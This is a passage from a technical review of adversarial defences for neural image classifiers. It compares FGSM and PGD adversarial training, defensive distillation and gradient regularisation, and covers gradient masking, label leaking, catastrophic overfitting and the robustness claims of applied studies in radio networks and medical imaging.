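According to the thesis, gradient regularisation does slightly better than FGSM training on adversarial examples transferred from undefended networks, but worse under white-box FGSM. Tuning partly explains the transfer result. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose $\lambda$ to maximise validation accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, provided that clean accuracy stayed at or above 97% of its usual level. They fixed the distillation temperature and the training epsilon in advance, so distillation and FGSM training were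 not tuned this way.

Lyu and colleagues showed that, to a first approximation, FGSM training also penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Even so, the two methods didn't produce similar networks. The FGSM-trained network's gradients were about as large as the undefended network's. The approximation holds for small steps, and a step of 0.3 is apparently too large for it to describe what the network learns.

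On MNIST at an epsilon of 0.4, adversarial examples generated from the FGSM-trained network fooled the two defended networks on largely different images. On SVHN, a network that combined both defences had the best accuracy under white-box FGSM and on examples from ordinary networks, but it still failed on examples from a gradient-regularised network.

Ross later penalised the sum of absolute values directly, using a larger network on CIFAR-10 and an epsilon of 2 pixel levels. This gave somewhat more robustness to white-box FGSM than the squared penalty, which is expected because FGSM limits the change to each pixel.

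All three defences slow training. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured slightly more than twice the usual time per batch for gradient regularisation and close to three times for FGSM training, while distillation doubles total training time.

### A comparison in which direct FGSM succeeded

One comparison seems to contradict the finding that distilled networks resist direct FGSM. Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether a group of ten networks voting together would resist attacks better than either defence. For reference, they attacked single networks with white-box FGSM and the basic iterative method, which took eight steps. These are the accuracies, with the epsilon of each attack on the 0–1 scale:

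| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM (0.3) | MNIST, iterative (0.2) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM (0.03) | CIFAR-10, iterative (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.12% | 37.91% | 9.06% | 79.84% | 17.78% | 11.92% |
| FGSM-trained | 99.02% | 35.86% | 54.20% | 77.12% | 17.78% | 31.07% |
| Distilled, $T = 10$ | 98.40% | 7.98% | 38.29% | 71.40% | 18.28% | 36.35% |

Direct FGSM reduced the distilled MNIST network's accuracy to 7.98%, below random guessing and far below the undefended network's. But Papernot and colleagues had found that direct FGSM failed at the same temperature.

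The most likely explanation is that Strauss and colleagues tested a different procedure. They describe dividing the first network's *probabilities* by the temperature and then applying a softmax, whereas defensive distillation divides the logits. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so at $T = 10$ the softmax inputs differ by at most 0.1. Even if the first network is certain of its answer, the soft label gives the correct class 0.109 and each of the other nine 0.099. They also don't mention raising the temperature while training the second network. If that network reproduced these labels at $T = 1$, the correct class's logit would exceed the others by only 0.1. If it was trained at $T = 10$, the gap would still be only 1 when the network was used at $T = 1$.

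Neither lead is close to saturating the softmax, so FGSM would have a normal gradient to follow. Labels this even also give the network little to learn from, which may be why clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than eight points, whereas Papernot and colleagues saw a slight rise. If the description is accurate, the experiment removed the saturation, which is the only thing that makes FGSM fail on a distilled network, and so removed the protection. The description could also be a mistake in the write-up, in which case the conflict remains.

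The FGSM-trained rows are harder to explain, because training on FGSM examples gave no protection against FGSM on either dataset, although Goodfellow and colleagues and Papernot and colleagues had both found large gains on MNIST. Strauss and colleagues don't give a separate epsilon for training, and they trained for only 10 passes through MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that error on FGSM images keeps changing after clean error has settled, so training may have stopped too early. The two identical CIFAR-10 figures of 17.78% could be a coincidence or a copying error.

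The gap on MNIST, 35.86% against 37.91%, is too small to be meaningful, since two other undefended networks in the same study, with slightly different designs or training samples, scored 35.22% and 40.45%. Individual FGSM results can vary even more. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times on MNIST and found an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. A separate implementation reached 66% on a model for which DEEPSEC had reported 30.4%.

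Under the iterative attack, both defended networks kept much more accuracy than the undefended one. This doesn't establish that they were more robust, because Strauss and colleagues never tested them on transferred examples, and their ensemble results show that the attack could fail. Against an ensemble of ten networks trained on different samples of MNIST, the attack left 70.68% accuracy when it followed one network's gradient and 92.33% when it averaged all ten, even though an attacker with more information should do at least as well.

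The two defences had opposite effects on an ensemble's accuracy under direct FGSM on MNIST. With no other defence, the ensemble scored 57.16%. Adding FGSM training to its members raised this to 87.03%, while adding distillation, as Strauss and colleagues implemented it, lowered it to 9.54%.

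## FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On MNIST, FGSM training made networks much harder to fool with FGSM, although transferred examples showed that some of the white-box results overstated robustness. The overstatement is far larger on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where FGSM training can produce a network that is more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images but gets every image wrong under PGD.

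### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet when researchers had tested defences only on much smaller datasets. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions and gave each 0.3 times the weight of a clean image, so clean images made up about 77% of the total weight. They drew a new epsilon between 0 and 16 (out of 255) for each attacked image, because networks trained at one fixed epsilon were robust only at that value.

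In their main experiment, they used the one-step attack aimed at the least likely class instead of ordinary FGSM. They found that training on any one-step method gave some robustness to all the other one-step methods they tested. The table shows accuracy on the 50,000 validation images.

| Attack | Network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Undefended | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
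| One step, least likely class | Adversarially trained | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Undefended | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarially trained | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, untargeted | Undefended | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, untargeted | Adversarially trained | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

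FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and raised accuracy under the one-step attack by more than 40 points. A deeper network did slightly better, losing 0.6 points on clean images. The gain almost disappeared under iterative attacks, and the trained network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one under the untargeted iterative attack. The one-step results are also suspect, because accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.5% as epsilon grew from 2 to 8, and true robust accuracy can't increase with epsilon.

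Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. Iterative examples did, however, transfer poorly between models. At an epsilon of 16, FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy more than half the time, compared with about 14% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. The researchers concluded that this gave a one-step-trained network some indirect protection against attackers without white-box access.

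### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with ordinary FGSM, the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% under attack at an epsilon of 2, and 88.7% at an epsilon of 8. The attack at 8 therefore changed the network's answer from wrong to right on at least 6,050 of the 50,000 images.

They call this label leaking, and it arises as follows:

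1. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss for the true label, so the perturbation depends on the label as well as on the image.
2. With only one step, this dependence is simple, like the fixed pattern that FGSM adds or subtracts in a two-class linear model.
3. During training, the network receives these patterns together with the true labels. It can lower its loss by learning which patterns go with which labels.
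4. At test time, the attacker uses the true label again, and the network can recover it from the perturbation even when it would have misclassified the clean image.

The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict.

The remedy is to compute the attack from the label that the network predicts for the clean image. The perturbation then depends only on the image and the weights, so it can't carry any extra information about the correct label. This version differs from FGSM with the true label only on images that the network already misclassifies, which an attacker has no need to change.

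Predicted-label FGSM works well for measuring robustness, but training on it did little to improve robustness on ImageNet. A network trained this way had 43.2% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at an epsilon of 2, compared with 40.7% for an undefended network. Training on the least likely class gave 72.9%, with almost the same clean accuracy. Ross and Doshi-Velez got robustness to white-box FGSM from predicted-label training on smaller datasets, so the failure may be particular to ImageNet or to this set-up.

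Label leaking can't explain why the main ImageNet network failed under iterative attacks, since the least-likely-class method never uses the true label.

### How the loss surface bends

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the reason in the training objective. One-step training lowers the loss at a single point near each image, the point that the one-step attack reaches. A robust network has a low loss there because its loss is low everywhere within epsilon. But a network can also satisfy the objective if its gradient leads the attack to a harmless point while the loss is high elsewhere:

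$$J(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x')$$

The weights determine both the network's predictions and the direction of the FGSM attack, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack instead of making the network robust. The training loss is low in both cases, so minimizing it doesn't favor the robust network.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this had happened by comparing the adversarially trained ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues with an undefended Inception v3 on 1,000 test images. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached against the undefended network, but only 7% against the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 for the undefended network and 0.02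 for the adversarially trained one.

The gradients averaged 0.17 in size, compared with 0.10 without the defence. Distillation shrinks the gradients and leaves the attacker no direction to follow, whereas FGSM training leaves a misleading one. One-step examples made on the FGSM-trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused errors on 31.1% of images when transferred to an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the undefended Inception v3.

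If the surface bends sharply only close to the clean image, an attacker can move away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built this into a new attack, which first moves every pixel up or down at random by $\alpha$ and then spends the rest of epsilon on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\text{random noise}), \qquad x'' = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x', y))$$

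For ImageNet they applied the same idea to the least-likely-class attack, with $\alpha$ equal to half of epsilon. These are the error rates on 10,000 test images at an epsilon of 16 (out of 256), for Inception v3 and a larger network, Inception ResNet v2:

| Attack | Inception v3, undefended | Inception v3, trained | Inception ResNet v2, undefended | Inception ResNet v2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
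| White-box, one step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| White-box, random move and one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| White-box, two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The transferred attack was weaker than the white-box attack on the undefended networks, as expected, but stronger on the trained ones. The indirect protection that Kurakin and colleagues had expected was therefore smaller than it seemed. The random move more than doubled the error of the trained Inception v3. It also outperformed a second gradient step, so the gradient at the clean image was less useful to the attack than a random direction. Two gradient steps still did better on Inception ResNet v2, so the distortion was less severe.

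### Training on other networks' examples

Ensemble adversarial training generates some of the adversarial examples on fixed, pre-trained networks, so the network being trained can't weaken those examples by changing its own loss surface. Tramèr and colleagues replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples. For each batch, they picked the source of these examples at random from the current network and two or three fixed ones.

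They then attacked the trained model with adversarial examples made on networks not used in training. The last column below gives the highest error rate these transfer attacks caused.

| Network and training | Clean error | White-box one-step error | Worst transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
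| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training is clearly better than one-step training against transferred examples, though it lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points. It looks worse when tested only with the white-box one-step attack. Ensemble training also made the one-step attack more informative again. On the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, the attack reached 13% or 18% of the iterative attack's loss, compared with 7% after one-step training.

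The method doesn't protect against white-box attackers. Under iterative and random-start attacks, error rates were similar to those of the network trained on one-step attacks. Reducing gradient masking therefore made the tests more reliable but didn't make the network robust to the strongest attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues entered the Inception ResNet v2 network in a 2017 competition in which attackers could not query the defences. It came first of 70 entries in the opening round, averaging 95.3% accuracy on deliberately easy images. Once the network was public, other teams built on it and attacked it directly. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%.

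### Standard, FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of FGSM and PGD adversarial training. They trained a ResNet and a version ten times wider separately on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. They measured accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under white-box attacks at an epsilon of 8/255. The "random FGSM" column refers to the random-start attack of Tramèr and colleagues.

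| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | Random FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

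The wide network with standard training has the highest clean accuracy. FGSM reduces its accuracy to 32.7% and PGD reduces it to 3.5%, so FGSM fails on many images that have adversarial examples within the perturbation limit.

On CIFAR-10, FGSM training lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points. Accuracy on FGSM examples is 95.1%, higher than on clean images, which Mądry and colleagues attribute to label leaking. Under PGD the network gets every image wrong, slightly worse than with no defence. Under the random-start attack, which had revealed the ImageNet network's weakness, accuracy is 95.0%, so passing that test isn't enough to show that a network is robust either.

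PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points for the wide network and 13.3 for the simple one, more than FGSM training does. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under FGSM is almost 40 points below that of the FGSM-trained network, so anyone testing with FGSM alone would choose the wrong defence. But the PGD-trained network still classifies 45.8% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. Its accuracy is similar under both attacks, as one would expect when the gradient is a reasonable guide to nearby errors.

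Transferring FGSM examples between networks exposes the masking without an iterative attack. The FGSM-trained wide network scored 95.1% on white-box FGSM examples but 53.7% on those made on an undefended wide network. FGSM examples made on the FGSM-trained network were weak, leaving an undefended wide network with 75.8% accuracy, compared with 21.3% for examples made on another undefended copy.

Mądry and colleagues criticize FGSM training only at large epsilons. When epsilon is small enough, the loss is often close to linear around each image, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

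### Catastrophic overfitting

A network that ends FGSM training with 0% accuracy under PGD may have been robust earlier in training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tracked PGD accuracy during training and found that the network became reasonably robust to PGD, then lost all of that robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the data). They named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it had caused earlier attempts at FGSM training to fail.

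*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so monitoring FGSM accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse.

Wong and colleagues prevented the collapse by starting FGSM from a random point. They changed each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly from −epsilon to epsilon, took one gradient step of size $\alpha$, and clipped the total change to epsilon. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) had already reported that a random start prevented label leaking and made networks trained on one-step attacks quite robust.

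Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their own random-start attack, and its PGD accuracy was only 18.0%. When Wong and colleagues repeated that training with ten random seeds, accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their own version of the training averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one point, so the details of the random start appear to matter.

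On CIFAR-10 they tested each network at 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, no random start, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
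| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 9 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

The early-stopped runs checked the network with a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images, which takes little compute. If accuracy under this attack suddenly drops, the defender goes back to the network saved before the drop. Early stopping preserves much of the robustness but lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points in these experiments.

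Random-start FGSM training provides most of the benefit of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. Wong and colleagues describe the two methods as equally effective. Their best FGSM result matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training, but their own PGD-trained network reached 50.69%.

They also checked this robustness on two small MNIST networks with exact verification. This method proves whether any misclassified image exists within epsilon of the original, so the result doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. At an epsilon of 0.1, they confirmed robustness on 96.8% of images after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Exact verification was too slow at an epsilon of 0.3 or on larger datasets.

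On ImageNet, FGSM training with a random start gave 60.90% clean and 43.43% PGD accuracy at 2/255, and 55.45% clean and 30.18% PGD accuracy at 4/255. Kurakin and colleagues' network had a higher clean accuracy of 77.4%, but its accuracy under iterative attack fell to about 30% at 2/255 and as low as 7.5% at 4/255. The networks and training schedules differ, so one can't attribute the whole gap to the random start.

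### What happens at the collapse

Wong and colleagues suspected that networks collapsed because the FGSM training examples lacked variety. Without a random start, FGSM moves almost every pixel by exactly epsilon, so the network might learn to resist only changes of that size. PGD attacks on collapsed networks did tend to find changes between zero and epsilon.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on PGD examples in which they forced every pixel change to exactly plus or minus epsilon. Accuracy under PGD attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training. Training therefore doesn't need changes smaller than epsilon, provided that the attack finds a harmful combination of signs.

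In their view, the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. Some pixels start on one side of the original value and end on the other, without reaching the limit. For an image with $d$ input values, the average Euclidean length of the change is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With the recommended $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, the random-start perturbation has a length of about $0.89\,\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, this is the length of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. The straight-line approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, so if the shorter length explains the benefit of the random start, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 should do equally well. With early stopping in every case, PGD accuracy at 8/255 was nearly the same for the shorter step (45.35%) and the random start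 (45.60%), compared with 36.35% for the full FGSM step.

They measured the quality of the approximation with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ within epsilon of it:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x, y),\; \nabla_x J(x+\eta, y)\big)$$

If the loss is linear within epsilon, alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. During the collapse at epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the clean image was almost unrelated to the gradients around it. The curved loss surface that Tramèr and colleagues had described appeared suddenly during training.

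The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. A small random change to the image switched many of its outputs on or off, which changed the direction of the gradient. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't identify particular filters responsible in deep networks, so this mechanism is established only for the small one.

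More recent papers describe the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which has learned to give a particular answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger pattern. In this account, the FGSM perturbation is the trigger, an idea similar to label leaking.

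*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) examines the weights every 100 batches instead of once per epoch. In its experiment with plain FGSM training, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The training objective did not reflect the direction in which the weights were moving, and once-per-epoch records contained no consistent warning. These accounts are compatible with a loss of local linearity and support Wong and colleagues' advice to run a multi-step attack during training.

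### Remedies at larger epsilon

On CIFAR-10, all the methods that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared performed almost equally well up to an epsilon of 6/255. Beyond that, plain FGSM training collapsed. Adding a random start kept it working up to 9/255, but at 10/255 its accuracy under PGD was 0%. Even with early stopping, random-start training reached only 22.24% under PGD at 16/255, while ten-step PGD training reached 30.65%. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at large epsilons, so using more steps does not always prevent collapse.

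Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for poor gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x J(x, y),\; \nabla_x J(x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

GradAlign's penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, whereas gradient regularisation penalises its size. With GradAlign, FGSM training didn't collapse at any epsilon up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 or 12/255 on SVHN, nor in further CIFAR-10 runs at 24/255 and 32/255. Robust accuracy came close to that of ten-step PGD training, and clean accuracy was the same. GradAlign therefore avoids the extra loss of clean accuracy that comes with early stopping, but not the loss that PGD training itself causes.

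Training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because the defender has to differentiate through the gradient. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning, and on CIFAR-10 it rises from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2.0 at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose these values using the test set, which may make the results slightly optimistic.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, looked for a version that needed less computation. Aligning the logits instead of the gradients halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then found that they could drop the alignment term and keep only the random noise, as long as they added it to the image rather than to the perturbation. *SORA* (2026) reviews the remedies, including another 2022 method that improves on the random start by using larger noise and not clipping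 the result. Other methods in its review adjust the step size during training, in one case separately for each image, or start each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training.

The ImageNet results show less clearly when these remedies are needed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 even with plain FGSM training, so GradAlign wasn't needed to prevent it. At 6/255, random-start training collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern. They lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with several random seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

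## Comparisons in radio networks, medical imaging and image classification

Applied researchers still test the two original defences, often with FGSM as the main attack, and some find that distillation works. None of the studies below reports both white-box and transfer attacks on its defended networks, although comparing the two would be the most direct check for gradient masking. Other patterns in published results can also indicate masking.

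### Five warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that shouldn't appear if a white-box attack is working properly.

| Warning sign | Why an effective attack wouldn't produce it |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can reach every image that the single step can |
| A transfer or gradient-free attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can use the same examples |
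| An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100% of the time | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling (of 100,000 points, say) finds errors that the gradient missed | A search guided by a useful gradient should do better than chance |
| Raising epsilon doesn't raise the success rate | Every change allowed at a small epsilon is also allowed at a larger one |

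Thermometer encoding, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues examined, shows why it is useful to compare transfer and white-box attacks. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, which has no useful gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box iterative attack at an epsilon of 0.031, but only 67% on transferred examples. When Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation for the missing gradient, accuracy fell to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

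The list doesn't catch every case of gradient masking. If a distilled network's gradient has rounded to zero, FGSM and the basic iterative method both leave the image unchanged, so the one-step attack doesn't beat the iterative one. On the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, PGD did far more damage than FGSM, as is normal for an iterative attack. In both cases, transferred adversarial examples reveal the masking.

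A weak attack can also produce a warning sign of gradient masking when there is none, so results from an undefended network are a useful baseline. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), an undefended MNIST network lost about the same accuracy to FGSM and 20-step PGD at an epsilon of 0.02, and lost more to PGD than to FGSM at most larger values.

*Trans-defense* (2025) compares defences on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. With defensive distillation, accuracy was 84.75% under FGSM, 87.24% under the basic iterative method and 75.29% under PGD. PGD may have done the most damage because its random start carried it away from places where the gradient had vanished.

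The reversal is much larger in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025), although that paper studies robust distillation, in which a student learns from an adversarially trained teacher. One student, whose teacher had trained on PGD examples, scored 88.94% under PGD at an epsilon of 0.1 and 37.43% under FGSM. Its clean accuracy was 88.19%, so PGD did not appear to reduce its accuracy.

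### Radio-network control

In an Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN), a mobile operator can install third-party apps that help run the network. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked two such apps in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. One uses spectrograms, pictures of a radio signal's frequencies over time, to detect interference from a jammer. The other selects one of six actions, such as switching off a spare cell to save power, based on how busy the cells are.

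The attacker controls another app, which can read and alter the shared data but can't see the target's model. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker records the target's inputs and decisions.
2. The attacker trains surrogate networks to reproduce those decisions. The best surrogate for the interference app, a DenseNet121, agreed with it 99.6% of the time.
3. The attacker runs FGSM on the surrogate, either separately for each input or to build one universal perturbation that works on most inputs.
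4. The attacker adds the perturbation to the data before the target reads it.

Universal perturbations matter here because the interference app works in cycles of under a second. FGSM on DenseNet121 took four seconds per spectrogram, so 87.5% of spectrograms would have reached the app unaltered. For the power-saving app, the universal perturbation is designed to produce one chosen action.

Gajjar and colleagues measure accuracy and two success rates, one for the chosen wrong action and one for any wrong action, both as shares of all attempted attacks. They also report the average perturbation distance (APD), defined as the average Euclidean length of the change. The interference app's APDs don't fit this definition and look like an average change per value instead. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.05 has an APD of 0.050, but changing all 49,152 values of a spectrogram by 0.05 gives a Euclidean length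 of about 11. For the power-saving app, APD is often several times epsilon, which is impossible for an average change per value, so the two apps' APDs aren't comparable.

These are the results against the undefended apps with DenseNet121 as the surrogate:

| Epsilon | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference app: accuracy, separate FGSM for each input | 91.8% | 87.2% | 66.2% | 39.8% | 22.1% |
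| Interference app: accuracy, universal perturbation | 99.4% | 98.8% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
| Power-saving app: chosen wrong action | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 32.4% |
| Power-saving app: any wrong action | 12.2% | 16.6% | 23.2% | 69.7% | 63.8% |

The interference app's accuracy falls steadily, as expected. Against the power-saving app, the targeted success rate drops to zero at 0.2, jumps at 0.3 and drops again at 0.5. This app had no defence and the attack used another network's gradients, so the swings show that the attack was unreliable, though they would be a warning sign in a white-box test of a defence. Gajjar and colleagues suggest that clipping the perturbed data to the legal range spoiled some of the perturbations.

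They then defended the apps with distillation and adversarial training. To adversarially train the interference app, they perturbed 1,500 clean spectrograms at seven epsilons from 0.02 to 0.5 and trained on the resulting 10,500 examples together with the originals. In their plots of accuracy against APD, distillation raised the APD the attacker needed by 0.05, and adversarial training raised it by 0.16. An APD of 0.35 was still enough to defeat adversarial training.

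For the power-saving app, adversarial training gave better overall protection as measured by targeted success, but distillation did better at low epsilons and less consistently at high ones. The low-epsilon result is weak evidence for distillation. If the attacker used DenseNet121 here too, targeted success against the undefended app was only 6.0%, 1.7% and 0.0% at the three lowest epsilons, which leaves almost nothing for a defence to prevent. Targeted success can also leave out most of the harm. At an epsilon of 0.2, the attack never produced the action the attacker intended, but the undefended app still chose a wrong action 23.2% of the time.

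The advantage of adversarial training is larger, but the evidence for it has a different problem. Gajjar and colleagues made the training examples with DenseNet121, the same surrogate that the attacker used, so the defended app was trained on nearly the same attack that it faced in the test. They describe this as a realistic scenario, but a real defender wouldn't know which surrogate an attacker had chosen, and an attacker who met resistance could train another. They had already built surrogates from MobileNet, ResNet and a single-layer network, and attacking the defended apps with those would have shown whether the protection extended beyond DenseNet121.

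Their procedure also differs from FGSM adversarial training as Goodfellow and colleagues defined it, because the adversarial examples came from a separate network instead of the model as it trained. It is closer to the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues, but with only one outside network.

Underflow can't explain the distillation result, because the attacker never used the distilled network's gradients. This makes the extra 0.05 more informative than a white-box FGSM score would be, and it fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that distillation makes transfer harder without preventing it. But Gajjar and colleagues give no temperature and cite a general survey of knowledge distillation for the method, so they may not have followed the defensive procedure. They also give no clean accuracy for any defended app. The study shows that an attacker without access to the model can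 defeat both defences, but it doesn't show which defence would be more robust against an unfamiliar surrogate or a white-box attack.

### Medical imaging

In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to sort images of skin lesions into five diagnostic classes. They compared adversarial training, distillation and a hybrid that combines adversarial training with clean-up steps such as JPEG compression and median filtering.

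| Defence | Effect on attacks | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Success rate down 58% | Down 12% | Training about 1.8 times as long |
| Distillation | Success rate down 38%, less against PGD | Not given | Inference 15% longer |
| Hybrid | 72% of adversarial inputs blocked | Down 3% | Not given |

The reductions are hard to interpret without the success rate before the defence, which Gerhart and Iyangar don't report. If that rate was 60%, a 58% relative reduction leaves 25.2%, but a reduction of 58 percentage points leaves 2%. The clean-accuracy figures have the same ambiguity. Gerhart and Iyangar describe the hybrid as preserving 89% of the original accuracy and also as a drop of only 3%. Both can be right only if 89% is the hybrid's actual accuracy and the undefended network scored about 92%. Adversarial training would then have lowered clean accuracy to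 80% or 81%.

The paper also leaves the strength of the attacks unclear. The only attack in its methods section is Nightshade, which poisons training images so that a model learns the wrong associations. FGSM and PGD alter images after training, and a defence against one kind of attack may not help against the other. The results refer to "evasion attacks", and the discussion describes most of the simulated attacks as white-box, but the paper gives no epsilon, number of PGD steps or distillation temperature.

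Gerhart and Iyangar say that they generated both FGSM and PGD examples during training. FGSM training roughly doubles training time, and PGD training with several steps takes far longer. The increase of only 1.8 times in their training time suggests that most of the examples were FGSM examples or that PGD took very few steps.

The 15% increase in inference time is also odd. The paper attributes it to added model complexity and temperature scaling, but defensive distillation shouldn't slow the deployed network.

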